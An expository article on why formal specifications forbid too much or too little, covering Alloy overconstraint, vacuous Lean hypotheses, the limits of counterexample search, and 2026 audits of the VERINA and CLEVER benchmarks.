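False alarms can also make a specification worse. The language model revises its draft when a check fails, and it could pass the third check by adding a rule that allows only one of the correct outputs. Two of the 188 specifications that the system generated for VERINA, a benchmark of programming tasks in Lean, contained restrictions of this kind, such as a tie-breaking rule that the task didn't mention. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a preference for specifications with a single output, but don't say whether the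 third check contributed. Both specifications reject some intended outputs, so they are unsound by the paper's own definition, although Feng and colleagues describe them as "still sound".

The definition of completeness allows several intended outputs. A test could list all of them, here 3 and 5, and the tool could then try only outputs that aren't on the list. This works when there are few correct outputs. Otherwise the tool needs another way to recognise them, which may be as hard as writing the specification.

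Other methods obtain their wrong outputs differently, but they don't avoid the problem entirely:

- In *SpecRL*, a language model suggests plausible mistakes, such as results that are off by one. The score for completeness is the share of them that the specification rejects. The method compares outputs with those of a program that always gives the same result for the same input. But a program that always returns the *first* repeated element also does this, even if the task allows any of them.
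- *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) alters the program instead of its output. It runs the altered versions on the developers' tests, and a set of postconditions counts as complete if it catches every faulty version. Someone still has to decide which versions are faulty, since an altered program might return a different correct answer. The paper itself describes this measure as a proxy for completeness.

### Testing or proving

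Instead of running tests, a tool can try to *prove* what the specification implies about each one. Lahiri proposed this for Dafny, whose verifier relies on an SMT solver, an automatic prover that can handle arithmetic and arrays as well as true/false variables. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* describes a version that also uses altered outputs. For a precondition P, a postcondition Q, an input x and its correct output y, the implication

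$$P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, y)$$

must hold. If an altered output y′ takes the place of y, it must fail. This single formula also detects a precondition that excludes x, because the implication is then true for every output, including the wrong ones.

A proof doesn't require the specification to be executable, and it can cover every wrong output at once, whereas testing covers only those the tool tries. But if the verifier finds no proof for a wrong output, the postcondition may reject that output, or the verifier may be too weak to find the proof. If the method counts both cases as rejections, a weak verifier makes the specification look better than it is. A wrong output found by Plausible doesn't have this ambiguity, because Lean has proved that the postcondition accepts it.

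Feng and colleagues tried the symbolic method in Lean and decided against it because even simple proofs took a lot of time and many calls to a language model. SMT solvers can handle a smaller share of the necessary proofs in Lean than in Dafny. According to their paper, testing catches the same kinds of fault with a fraction of the resources. They add that ATLAS, a system for Dafny that tries to prove that no other output is possible, often needs proofs that its SMT solver can't complete.

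Their running times come from a somewhat different comparison. On VERINA, testing took nine minutes to find its faults, while an AI prover took about eight hours to compare the benchmark's specifications with newly generated ones. The prover's task was harder because it had to show that two specifications agree on every input. Still, it seems sensible to run the faster tests first and save proofs for specifications that pass them.

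### A theorem that is suspiciously easy to prove

A theorem that is true but weaker than intended has no counterexample, and it usually has no output to alter. Sometimes the only warning is that the proof is much easier than expected, as when the quantifiers in the extreme value theorem are swapped.

In November 2025, Aristotle proved a Lean version of Erdős Problem 124, which had been open for almost 30 years. The problem starts with different whole numbers $d_1, \ldots, d_r$ that are all at least 3 and satisfy

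$$\frac{1}{d_1 - 1} + \cdots + \frac{1}{d_r - 1} \ge 1$$

For example, the sum is exactly 1 for 3, 4 and 7. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power of each $d_i$ used at most once. The number 1 counts as a power.

The answer follows from Brown's criterion, a known result about endless lists of whole numbers in ascending order that start with 1. If each later number is at most one more than the sum of all the numbers before it, every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list. Here, for any power M in the list, the powers of $d_i$ smaller than M add up to at least $(M-1)/(d_i-1)$. Summing over all the $d_i$ gives at least $M - 1$, as the criterion requires.

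In the original 1996 paper, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed a harder problem that allows only powers above a chosen exponent. This excludes 1, so the argument here fails. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, says that Erdős left out a key hypothesis when he restated the problem. That hypothesis limits which sums count as an answer, so it is really part of the conclusion. Leaving it out therefore makes the theorem weaker, whereas leaving out a hypothesis normally makes a theorem stronger.

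Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a Lean forum whether Aristotle's proof was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the Lean statement was correct, and remarked on how short the proof was. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, then confirmed that Aristotle had solved a problem Erdős had posed in two collections from 1997, so the Lean statement matched a published text.

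It is less clear whether that text matched what Erdős meant. Mindplex quotes Tao calling it a "weaker version of the problem". Bloom says Erdős may have had the harder version in mind and written it down incorrectly, but calls this "pure speculation". The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which Bloom takes as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If so, Erdős may have meant what he wrote.

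Participants also disagreed about how much one can infer from a short proof. Buzzard argued that most interesting problems are unlikely to have one, and cited a theorem of logic that guarantees some statements have extremely long proofs. James Hanson objected that those statements may be very artificial, so the theorem is little evidence about problems that interest mathematicians. He still thought it reasonable to guess that someone had written the problem down incorrectly. Bloom suggested that the problem may have stayed open for so long because nobody had seriously tried to solve it. An easy proof is a good reason to reread the statement, but the problem may simply be easy.

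For another Erdős problem, number 480, the mistake was in the formalization, and the mathematician John Baez reports that it let Aristotle find a trivial proof. A mistake can be noticed this way only if it makes the theorem easy to prove. If someone formalizes a difficult inequality and forgets to ask when equality holds, the rest may still be hard to prove, and in that case the proof won't look suspicious.

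## Why is it harder to see that a specification forbids too much?

If a specification allows too much, a tool that displays its instances can show an unwanted one, and the user only has to recognise it. The tool can't show a case that the specification wrongly forbids, because that case isn't an instance. The user has to notice that it is missing, and can only be sure of this after going through every instance in the scope.

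Alloy Tools' short note *Underconstraint* says a missing constraint is fairly easy to catch, because an absurd counterexample shows what to rule out. Its companion, *Overconstraint*, says accidental overconstraint takes up more debugging time than any other problem for most people, and calls underconstraint much less serious. Underconstraint may be less serious for someone who constantly inspects instances, but the claim is less convincing for verified programs such as IronFleet, where a missing requirement let a serious bug pass verification.

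Checking assertions doesn't help, because every added constraint removes instances, and some of these may have been counterexamples. An overconstrained model can therefore pass checks that the correct model would fail. If the constraints contradict each other, every assertion passes because there are no instances to violate it.

### A tree without leaves

In *Extending Alloy with Partial Instances*, Montaghami and Rayside describe the first exercise in their Alloy classes at the University of Waterloo. The model has nodes, each with an optional left and right child, and an empty predicate, `wellFormedTree`, to hold the rules of a binary tree. The lecturer shows an instance, the students say what is wrong with it, and the lecturer translates their objection into Alloy.

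Students often notice a node whose left and right child are the same node. They object that the left and right children cannot be equal, and the lecturer writes:

```
all n: Node | n.left != n.right
```

The students are usually satisfied with this. But as in the earlier tree model, the constraint also forbids leaves, because a leaf's two empty fields are equal. Every node therefore needs at least one child. In a finite structure, following children from any node must eventually lead back to a node already visited, so every instance that has any nodes contains a cycle.

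Montaghami and Rayside report from their teaching experience that students typically take 15 or 20 minutes to realise this. They didn't measure the time, but the numbers of instances may explain the delay. The table counts instances separately even if they differ only in node names.

| Constraints | No nodes | 1 node | 2 nodes | 3 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `n.left != n.right` | 1 | 2 | 36 | 1,728 |
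| No cycles | 1 | 1 | 7 | 142 |
| No cycles and `n.left != n.right` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No cycles and `no n.left & n.right` | 1 | 1 | 5 | 79 |

With only the first constraint, the Analyzer can still display many instances. They contain cycles, but this looks like another missing constraint. Once someone adds a constraint that rules out cycles, only the empty instance remains.

Even then, the command `run wellFormedTree for 3` succeeds, because it allows *up to* three nodes, including none. Seater and Dennis explain in *Tutorial for Alloy Analyzer 4.0* that a statement about all members of an empty set is trivially true. So a structure without nodes satisfies both constraints, and the Analyzer reports that the predicate is consistent.

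Adding `n.left != n.right` also makes the check of `OneParent`, the assertion from the earlier tree model, misleading. Without that constraint, 63 of the 142 structures with three nodes and no cycles are counterexamples. With it, the check finds none, and the user might conclude that the constraint has also dealt with nodes that have two parents.

The constraint should instead require that the two sets have no member in common:

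```
all n: Node | no n.left & n.right
```

This holds for a leaf but fails for a node with the same child on both sides. Checking `OneParent` now finds 36 counterexamples with three nodes, which correctly shows that the model needs another constraint.

The faulty version was a literal translation of what the students said. In English, "the left and right children" suggests that both exist, but the formula applies to every node. The extreme value theorem had a similar problem, because its English version left out the word "non-empty".

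### Total and partial overconstraint

Overconstraint is *total* if no case satisfies the specification, and *partial* if the specification forbids some intended cases but still permits others. Searching for a single instance will detect total overconstraint if the scope is large enough, but it won't detect partial overconstraint.

Monperrus's lecture slides *Alloy* (2012) contain an example of a specification that forbids everything. In a model of a file system, the declaration `parent: Dir` gives every object exactly one parent directory, including the root, but another rule says the root has no parent. The model also requires a root to exist, so even a `run` command without conditions finds no instance. The corrected version uses `parent: lone Dir`, which allows an object to have no parent, and then requires a parent for everything except the root.

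Monperrus assumes that even slight overspecification leaves no instances. That holds for the file system model because it requires a root, but the tree model doesn't require any nodes, so the empty instance still satisfies it when it is overspecified.

A constraint can also forbid most of the intended cases and still leave reasonable ones. Suppose a model describes binary trees correctly, and its author adds a rule that a node has a left child exactly when it has a right child. The rule permits only three of the nine binary trees with up to three nodes: the empty tree, the single node, and the root with two children. All three are correct trees, so nothing in the diagrams shows that the rule excludes trees in which a node has only one child.

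### Asking for more than an empty instance

The simplest remedy is to require that the instance contains something:

```
run { wellFormedTree and some Node } for 3
```

If the predicate contains both `n.left != n.right` and the rule against cycles, this search fails and reveals the conflict. Monperrus uses the same kind of condition in a version of the file system without a root, where every object has a parent and no directory may be its own ancestor. The command requires at least one object and finds no instance. Without that requirement, it would have returned an empty file system.

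Lecture slides from the University of Iowa extend the idea to "realism constraints". For a model of a university, these require at least two courses, three undergraduates and a graduate student who teaches. According to the slides, users can add these conditions as facts or put them in a `run` command. The command seems safer, because a fact would overconstrain the model by forbidding universities with a single course.

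A search may also fail because the scope is too small. Alloy by default allows at most three atoms for each top-level signature, according to *Structural design with Alloy*, slides from the Portuguese research laboratory HASLab. If graduates and undergraduates are separate parts of one signature, the Iowa conditions require at least four people, so the search would fail in the default scope even if the model were correct.

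Searching for a tree that meets a condition such as `some Node` doesn't reveal that the rule about left and right children forbids too much, because a single node satisfies both. Searching each size separately does, because both two-node trees contain a node with one child, which the rule forbids. But this search misses any overly strict rule that still allows at least one tree of every size.

Users can also display what a constraint excludes by putting each constraint in its own predicate and asking for structures that violate that predicate and satisfy the others. For `n.left != n.right` and the rule against cycles, a search for structures with three nodes would find all 142 structures without cycles. In 79 of them, no node has the same child on both sides, so the user would soon see one that the constraint shouldn't exclude. This doesn't work for constraints written as facts, which hold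 in every command. Wrongly excluded structures are also harder to find if most of the excluded ones really are unwanted.

### Writing down cases that must remain possible

Partial overconstraint requires the right positive example, meaning a concrete case that the specification has to permit. Montaghami and Rayside propose a way to write such examples in Alloy. A *partial instance* fixes some or all of the atoms and relations in advance, and the solver fills in the rest. Kodkod already supported this, but Alloy's language had no direct way to express it. Their proposal adds an `inst` block:

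```
inst SingletonTree { Node = n, no left, no right, val = n->0 }
run wellFormedTree for SingletonTree expect 1

inst IllegalSelfLoops { Node = n, left = n->n, right = n->n }
run wellFormedTree for IllegalSelfLoops expect 0
```

The first block describes a tree with a single node, which stores the value 0. The second describes a node that is its own left and right child. After `expect`, a 1 means that the user expects an instance, and a 0 means that the user expects none. The two examples distinguish the versions of the constraint:

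| Content of `wellFormedTree` | Single node | Node that is its own child twice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Permitted | Permitted, wrongly |
| `n.left != n.right` | Forbidden, wrongly | Forbidden |
| `no n.left & n.right` | Permitted | Forbidden |

The last version passes both tests, but it still allows a node that is its own left child and has no right child. Excluding that node requires the rule against cycles, and a third example is needed to test that rule.

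Montaghami and Rayside compare this to test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before the program. These tests normally fail at first because the program does nothing yet. In Alloy, an empty predicate permits everything, so the positive examples pass from the beginning and fail only when somebody adds a constraint that is too strong. It therefore makes sense to rerun them after every change. Rerunning only the assertions wouldn't reveal such a fault, because they still hold when a model becomes overconstrained.

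An `inst` block can also give limits for a relation instead of its exact value. A positive example then passes if the specification permits at least one way of completing it, so leaving more open makes the test easier to pass. Leaving more open makes a negative example harder to pass, because it passes only if the specification forbids every completion.

An ordinary `run` command can describe an example too, though less conveniently. This one asks for a tree whose root has only a left child:

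```
run {
  wellFormedTree
  some disj a, b: Node | Node = a + b and left = a->b and no right
} for 2
```

The search fails if the model requires a node to have a left child exactly when it has a right child. The single node and the root with two children would both have satisfied that rule.

If a specification wrongly requires every parent in a binary tree to have two children, a valid tree in which a parent has only one child would expose the mistake, but someone has to think of that example. An author who added the rule by accident might write it, but one who believes the rule is correct probably won't. An AI system that writes both the specification and the examples can have the same problem, since one misunderstanding can affect both.

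### Finding the constraints that conflict

When a search finds no instance, the user has to find out which constraints are responsible. They can switch off individual constraints until an instance appears, but this takes time and can introduce new mistakes.

An *unsatisfiable core* is a subset of the constraints that has no solution by itself. When a SAT solver finds that a formula has no solution, it can produce a proof, and the clauses used in that proof form an unsatisfiable core. *Debugging overconstrained declarative models using unsatisfiable cores* presents these cores as a way to diagnose overconstrained models.

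According to slides from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, cores were added to Alloy 3 in 2004 but were too big to be useful. The solver works with clauses, and even a small set of clauses can come from many different Alloy constraints. *Finding Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of Declarative Specifications* (Torlak, Chang and Jackson, 2008) presents a method for finding an irreducible core of the specification itself, in which removing any one constraint makes the others satisfiable.

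Suppose the tree model forbids cycles, requires `n.left != n.right`, allows each node at most one parent, and the user asks for at least one node. The core contains three of these four conditions:

- *No cycles.* Without it, a node could be its own left child.
- *`n.left != n.right`.* Without it, a single leaf would be an instance.
- *At least one node.* Without it, the empty instance would be enough.

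The rule about parents is not in the core, so the user can ignore it. But the core doesn't show which of the other conditions is wrong, and a user could mistakenly change the model to allow cycles.

A positive example narrows down which constraint is at fault. If the user asks for a tree with a single leaf and nothing else, the core contains only one constraint from the model, `n.left != n.right`, because a single leaf satisfies all the others. This also works for partial overconstraint, because a search for an example that the model wrongly forbids will fail.

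When the search succeeds, there is no core to examine, so a plain `run` that returns the empty instance gives the user no warning about the conflict. A model can also contain several independent conflicts, and an irreducible core may cover only one of them, so the user may have to repeat the process after each repair.

Cores are also useful when a `check` finds no counterexample. If the core contains only facts, those facts contradict each other within the scope, so any assertion would have passed.

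### Hypotheses that can never hold

A vacuous theorem is totally overconstrained in its hypotheses, like the CombiBench problem about an infinite periodic word. The word W consists of two letters. In the problem, n is a positive integer and W has minimal period N, with N greater than $2^n$. The early Lean version contained these hypotheses:

```
(hN  : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
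```

The last hypothesis can't hold, because it also covers $N' = 0$, which is a period of every word. The corrected hypothesis covers only $N'$ with $0 < N' < N$.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a vacuity check that uses Lean's automatic tactics to try to prove that a theorem's hypotheses are contradictory, such as $x < 0$ and $x > 0$. If the tactics find a proof, the theorem is certainly vacuous, but if they don't, the hypotheses may still contradict each other. In the CombiBench problem, arithmetic alone isn't enough to prove the contradiction, because the proof has to choose N′ = 0 and use the definition of a period. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend careful human review or attempts at a proof for such cases.

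A positive example can show whether a specification forbids too much. Let n = 1, and let W repeat the letters abb forever. Its minimal period is 3, which is greater than $2^1$, so the theorem should cover it. Trying to confirm this in Lean with the original hypotheses would reveal the mistake, because it would require a proof that 0 is not a period. With the corrected hypotheses, the example shows that the theorem isn't vacuous.

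But one example can't show that the theorem covers *all* the intended cases. The precondition for searching a sorted array that required strictly increasing elements would also pass this test, because [1, 2, 3] satisfies it. Only a sorted array with duplicates, such as [1, 2, 2], would expose the fault.

### "And" in place of "if"

Writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q" can also make a program's specification impossible to satisfy, even though it looks right for every ordinary input. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks in Lean, and found this mistake in 15 of its reference specifications.

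Suppose a program f should return the largest element of a list, and its result for the empty list doesn't matter. If `IsMax m xs` means that m is the largest element of xs, the faulty and the correct specification are:

```
∀ xs, xs ≠ [] ∧ IsMax (f xs) xs
∀ xs, xs ≠ [] → IsMax (f xs) xs
```

For the list [3, 5], both versions of the specification require the result 5. For the empty list, the correct version accepts any result, but the faulty one is false whatever f returns. Since the faulty version also covers the empty list, no program can satisfy it. Tests with non-empty lists don't reveal this, and testers have little reason to try the empty list if its result doesn't matter.

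With "there exists", the danger is reversed. An array contains a negative number when some i is a valid position *and* the element there is negative. If the statement is instead written as "there exists an i such that if i is a valid position, then the element there is negative", any i outside the array makes it true.

Comparing a specification with a reference doesn't always expose the mistake. CLEVER accepts a new specification P if someone proves that it is equivalent to the reference Q in this sense:

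$$\forall f,\ \big(\forall x,\ P(f,x)\big) \leftrightarrow \big(\forall x,\ Q(f,x)\big)$$

If no program satisfies either of two specifications, they are equivalent, because both are false for every f. For example, a specification for the largest element is equivalent to one for the smallest if both contain the faulty "and". During the audit, the AI model Claude proved two equivalences between specifications that no program could satisfy.

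Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications for each input separately:

$$\forall f,\ \forall x,\ P(f,x) \leftrightarrow Q(f,x)$$

This would distinguish a specification for the largest element from one for the smallest, because they disagree about [3, 5]. It would still accept two specifications for the largest element that share the faulty "and", because they agree on every input, including the empty list.

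Their other suggestion is to require a *witness*, which is a program with a proof that it satisfies the specification. A witness rules out total overconstraint, where no program can satisfy the specification. But a program needs only one permitted output for each input, so it can satisfy a specification that wrongly forbids other outputs. If a task allows any repeated element but the specification allows only the first, a program that returns the first is a valid witness. In the audit, Claude wrote verified programs for 34 of the 81 tasks with a flawed specification or helper function. This is unsurprising for the 13 tasks where the flaw made the specification too weak, but the other 21 had different kinds of flaw.

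## What has been learned when no counterexample is found?

When Alloy finishes a `check` without finding a counterexample, it prints "No counterexample found. Assertion may be valid." The false assertion `OneParent` from the earlier tree model shows why the message includes "may". A node with two parents needs two other nodes, because no node may be its own descendant. The check therefore finds no counterexamples with a scope of two, but 63 with exactly three nodes. As Simons and Fernández y Fernández point out, Alloy searches exhaustively only within the scope.

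Other tools cover different things when they find no counterexample, and some results only look like a search that found nothing:

| Result | What the tool has covered |
|---|---|
| Alloy finds no counterexample | Every structure within the scope, up to renaming |
| Nitpick finds no counterexample | Every structure of the sizes it tried, with infinite types cut down to finite subsets |
| Quickcheck's exhaustive testing finds none | Every value it can generate up to the size limit |
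| Plausible reports success | By default, 100 random samples that satisfy the assumptions |
| The search runs out of time | At most the sizes it had already finished |
| The tester gives up | Too few samples that satisfy the assumptions |
| The tool can't execute the statement | Nothing |

According to Blanchette and Nipkow, Nitpick will eventually find any finite counterexample unless it runs out of time or memory. It can't always skip the smaller sizes. For example, the claim that a type has exactly three elements is false for two elements but true for three, so searching only size three would miss the counterexample. If two types can each have up to ten elements, there are 100 combinations of sizes to search. Nitpick needs to search only the largest combination if it first proves that a counterexample of one size guarantees counterexamples of all larger sizes.

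A search often finds no counterexample even when the statement is false. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and Nitpick refutes 54% of false statements, roughly as it did with the randomly altered theorems. If it finds nothing, the statement still has about a 32% chance of being false. For the theory about ordinals, Nitpick refuted only 12 of 200 statements. The same calculation then gives 48%, so the user would have learned almost nothing from the search. These figures are rough, because people's mistakes differ from random changes.

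### Do most faults show up in small cases?

The small scope hypothesis holds that testing all inputs within some small scope will find a high proportion of errors. *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues, 2012) traces it to a 1996 paper by Jackson and Damon. The hypothesis is an empirical claim about errors in general, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular error has a small counterexample.

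The best-known evidence comes from *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, a 2003 technical report by Marinov, Andoni and colleagues. They made between 205 and 297 altered versions, called *mutants*, of Java implementations of each of ten data structures. Each mutation was a small change, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or one variable with another. They ran the original and the mutants on every valid input up to a certain size, and counted a mutant as caught if its output differed from the original's, or if it crashed or ran for too long.

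| Data structure | Scope | Inputs | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 7 | 58,175 | 99.6% |
| Search tree | 7 | 41,300 | 99.3% |
| Disjoint sets | 5 | 1,246,380 | 95.1% |
| Red-black tree | 7 | 12,754 | 89.8% |
| Fibonacci heap | 5 | 941,058 | 88.9% |

For the other five, the tests caught between 92% and 97% of the mutants. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them. This was true of all the surviving Fibonacci heap mutants that the researchers inspected. They were less sure about the red-black tree, but its surviving mutants also passed every test at scope eight.

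One of the search tree mutants shows how a scope can be slightly too small. When the program removes a node, it may have to follow a chain of right children:

```
temp = left;
while (temp.right.right != null)
    temp = temp.right;    // mutant: temp = left.right
```

The two versions behave identically if the loop runs at most once. If the loop should run twice, the mutant keeps returning to the same node and never stops. Marinov and colleagues say that this happens with five nodes, but the program reaches the loop only if the removed node has two children, so it takes six. Six is also the scope at which their tests caught every search tree mutant that behaves differently from the original. Tests on trees with up to five nodes already execute every line of the program, so executing every line doesn't guarantee that tests will find the fault.

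Oetsch and colleagues repeated the experiment for answer-set programming, in which a program consists of logical rules that describe the solutions to a problem. The scope here is the number of different constants in the input. The tests eventually caught most mutants for all 20 problems, but for some problems a slightly smaller scope caught almost none:

| Problem | Mutants caught as the scope grows |
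|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 22% at 2, 43% at 3, 95% at 4 |
| Knight's tour | 0% at 5, 77% at 6 |
| Labyrinth | 6% at 6, 7% at 7, 94% at 8 |
| Extracting information with a grammar | 1% at 9, 1% at 10, 26% at 11, 47% at 12, 75% at 13 |

They suggest starting with a scope equal to the number of constants in the program plus the largest number of variables in any rule. If a larger scope caught no more mutants, they took this as a hint that the remaining mutants were equivalent to the original, and checked them by hand. The hint alone would be unreliable, since the rate for the grammar problem also stayed the same when the scope rose from 9 to 10.

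They also prove that, even for a very simple class of logic programs, no general method can decide whether passing every test within a given scope guarantees that a program is correct. But some individual claims do have such a scope, called a threshold, and *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* describes a way to find thresholds for certain Alloy formulas.

The false claim that every antisymmetric relation is transitive shows why a search for counterexamples can sometimes stop at a fixed size. Any counterexample must contain elements x, y and z such that the relation holds from x to y and from y to z, but not from x to z. Deleting all other elements leaves the relation antisymmetric, so the smaller relation is still a counterexample. So if a claim of this form has no counterexample with up to three elements, it has none at all.

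### A claim that no finite search can refute

A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs, and *surjective* if every element of the target type is an output. Consider the claim that every injective function from a type to itself is surjective.

The claim is true for a type with n elements, because an injective function has n different outputs and so every element is an output. It is false for the natural numbers, because the function $f(n) = n + 1$ is injective but never outputs 0.

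Increasing the scope from 3 to 300 doesn't help, because the claim is true for every finite size. Stating the claim in Isabelle for the natural numbers doesn't help either, because it then has a "for all" in its assumption and a "there exists" in its conclusion, and either one usually keeps Nitpick from finding a genuine counterexample. Someone has to think of the function $n + 1$ and prove that it is injective but not surjective.

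The same thing can happen with an ordinary model. Suppose an author asserts that every non-empty structure satisfying the faulty tree constraint `n.left != n.right` contains a cycle. An infinite tree would be a counterexample, but Alloy will never find one because it checks only finite structures. If the author means only finite trees, Alloy's answer is correct. Otherwise, the author needs a proof or a tool that can represent infinite structures.

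### What a hundred passing samples show

Suppose a fraction p of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions violates the claim. If a tester draws n of these inputs independently, the probability that it misses all the violations is

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Share of violating inputs (p) | Chance of missing them with 100 samples | With 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
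| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

If each sample has probability p of revealing a violation, a tester needs about 3/p samples to reduce the chance of missing a violation to 5%, which is 3,000 samples for p = 0.1%. Users can raise the number of samples in Plausible with the option `numInst`. The formula is an approximation for Plausible because, according to its documentation, the samples tend to get larger during a run, so p changes.

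The value of p also depends on how the tester generates its inputs. *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (Chin and Pearce, 2021) describes a tester for Whiley, a programming language with built-in preconditions and postconditions. By default it uses integers from −3 to 3, so p is zero for the false claim that every integer is below 4, and even trying every value in that range won't refute it.

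Its arrays have at most three elements by default, which gives

$$1 + 7 + 49 + 343 = 400$$

arrays of integers. The tester can try all of them or a random sample in which each array is equally likely. Chin and Pearce note that such samples tend to miss small arrays, because most of the arrays are large. With a sample of 40, the tester has a 90% chance of missing the empty array, which is often the counterexample when someone forgets to require a non-empty input.

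Marinov and colleagues compared exhaustive testing of inputs up to one size with testing equally many random inputs from the next size up. The random inputs caught fewer mutants for five data structures, equally many for three, and more for two. The researchers conclude that exhaustive testing can be more effective, but the differences hardly favour it. Where random inputs did worse, the share of mutants they caught was at most one percentage point lower, while for the Fibonacci heap it was five points higher.

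### When the assumptions reject almost every sample

If a claim is about sorted lists, a simple tester generates random lists and discards the unsorted ones. Ten distinct numbers have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, only one of which is ascending. The tester would need about 363 million attempts to collect 100 sorted lists of this length.

When a tester gives up, the user at least learns that there is a problem. The result is more misleading if the lengths vary. If the tester chooses every length from 0 to 10 equally often, about a quarter of its lists are sorted, so it quickly collects 100 samples and reports success. But a list of k distinct numbers is sorted with probability 1/k!, so 92% of the accepted lists have at most two elements, and only about one in 270 has five or more. The test provides very little evidence about longer lists, even though all 100 samples satisfied the assumption.

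One solution is to skip groups of inputs that the precondition would reject. For trees with up to three nodes, the tester Korat, which Marinov and colleagues used, has a search space of 1,769,472 ways to fill in the fields, but these include only 15 different search trees. Korat runs the precondition on a candidate and records which fields it reads. For example, if the root's left and right child are the same node, the precondition returns false after reading only three fields. Korat can then skip all 27,648 candidates with the same values in those fields, because the precondition would reject them for the same reason. It still finds every valid tree within the scope.

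Another solution is to write a generator that produces only valid inputs, like the earlier one for pairs with $x \le y$. For a sorted list, it can choose a starting number and then repeatedly add a random nonnegative amount.

A custom generator can also exclude too much. If the amounts it adds are always at least 1, the list never contains duplicates. A program that should return the first position of a value in a sorted list but returns the last will then pass every test, because the two positions differ only when the value occurs more than once. Increasing the number of samples won't help. Whoever writes the generator should check that it can produce cases such as [1, 2, 2].

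### A complete search can still ask the wrong question

More time, a larger scope or a better generator can help a tool find a counterexample that exists. They don't help if the specification permits the fault. Marinov and colleagues' example of a specification, for a method that removes an element from a search tree, illustrates this. Its postcondition requires that:

- the result is still a valid search tree;
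- the tree no longer contains the element;
- the method returns true exactly when the element was there before.

A method that deletes the entire tree can meet all three conditions. The empty tree is valid and doesn't contain the element, and the method can check whether the element is present before deleting everything. With 2,950 trees at scope seven and seven possible elements to remove, this method would pass all 20,650 tests. It would also pass at every larger scope, and one could prove that it satisfies the specification for trees of any size.

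The experiment with mutants would have caught such a method because it compared each output with that of the original program. Someone writing a new specification usually has no correct program to compare with. Elsewhere in the same report, Marinov and colleagues give a stricter condition, that the elements afterwards must be the earlier elements without the removed one. With this condition, a scope of two is enough to find a counterexample, in which the tree contains only 1, the user asks the method to remove 2, and the 1 disappears.

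## How many faulty specifications have these tools caught, and which did they miss?

Benchmarks for AI systems are a convenient place to look for faulty specifications because they contain hundreds of formal statements, each with an English description of its intended meaning. In 2026, two groups of researchers audited benchmarks of programming tasks in Lean, and a third audited benchmarks of mathematical problems. The share of entries they found faulty ranged from a few per cent to half, largely because their methods detect different faults.

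### Testing two benchmarks with their own test cases

Feng and colleagues ran their three checks on the reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER, which the benchmarks' authors had written as model answers. The checks look for a rejected input, a rejected correct output or an accepted wrong output. The testing used the benchmarks' own test cases and no language model. Within a day, on one laptop, it found 13 issues in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER.

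For VERINA, they also used Aristotle to compare each reference with a specification their own system had generated, and inspected the pairs for which Aristotle found no proof. This raised the total to 16 but took hours, compared with nine minutes for testing.

| Benchmark | References | Postcondition too weak | Otherwise wrong | Faulty example program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 16 (8.5%) |
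| CLEVER | 161 | 16 | 1 (possibly) | 1 | 18 (11.2%) |

In 28 of the 34 cases, the postcondition was too weak. Weak postconditions may be the most common fault, but the third check tests for them, so we can't tell from the table whether they are.

VERINA acknowledged and corrected 15 of the 16 issues, and was still reviewing the last one when the paper appeared. CLEVER acknowledged all 18 but had not yet released corrections.

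### An audit of CLEVER by AI agents

Sosso and colleagues used a slower method on CLEVER and found far more. For each task, an AI agent wrote its own specification from the English description without seeing the reference specification. In a second run, an agent tried to prove in Lean that the two specifications agree. If they didn't, it had to explain why, preferably with a counterexample, and decide whether one of them contradicted the description or both were defensible readings.

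The researchers tried this with agents based on three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They combined the verdicts from Claude's runs into one list and inspected them for errors. The 161 entries divide as follows:

- 80 have a faulty reference, and one more relies on a faulty helper function.
- 65 have a reference that Claude proved equivalent to one of its own specifications.
- 13 have a defensible reference that none of Claude's specifications matched.
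- For the remaining 2, Claude produced no valid specification.

Half the references were judged faulty, so the reliability of these verdicts matters. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, which had no influence on the list, between them identified the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 faulty entries. The CLEVER team then reviewed every reported fault and accepted them all. Sosso and colleagues still call the references "arguably" erroneous because many of the descriptions are open to interpretation.

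They also considered whether the models had seen CLEVER during training. A model that had memorized the references would be more likely to repeat their mistakes than to flag them. The researchers also ran GPT-5.1, whose training data ends before CLEVER's release, on 16 randomly chosen entries. It flagged 7 of the 9 faulty references and none of the other 7.

The next table groups the faults by type and shows how many of the same entries testing had flagged. Five references appear in two rows because they have two types of fault.

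| Type of fault | References | Also flagged by testing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition in the wrong logical role, such as "and" for "if" | 15 | 4 | Accepts 0 as a number's largest divisor |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | 2 | A program that always returns −1 passes |
| "For all" covers inputs it shouldn't | 7 | 1 | An empty result always passes |
| Lean's arithmetic, types or default values | 11 | 0 | A negative difference becomes 0 |
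| "Or" or "there exists" that is trivially true | 5 | 2 | An empty list always passes |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | 3 | Asks for the smallest prime, not the largest |
| Missing requirement or special case | 12 | 1 | Digits of a binary number can be other than 0 and 1 |
| Unstated restriction | 2 | 1 | Demands more accuracy than two decimals allow |

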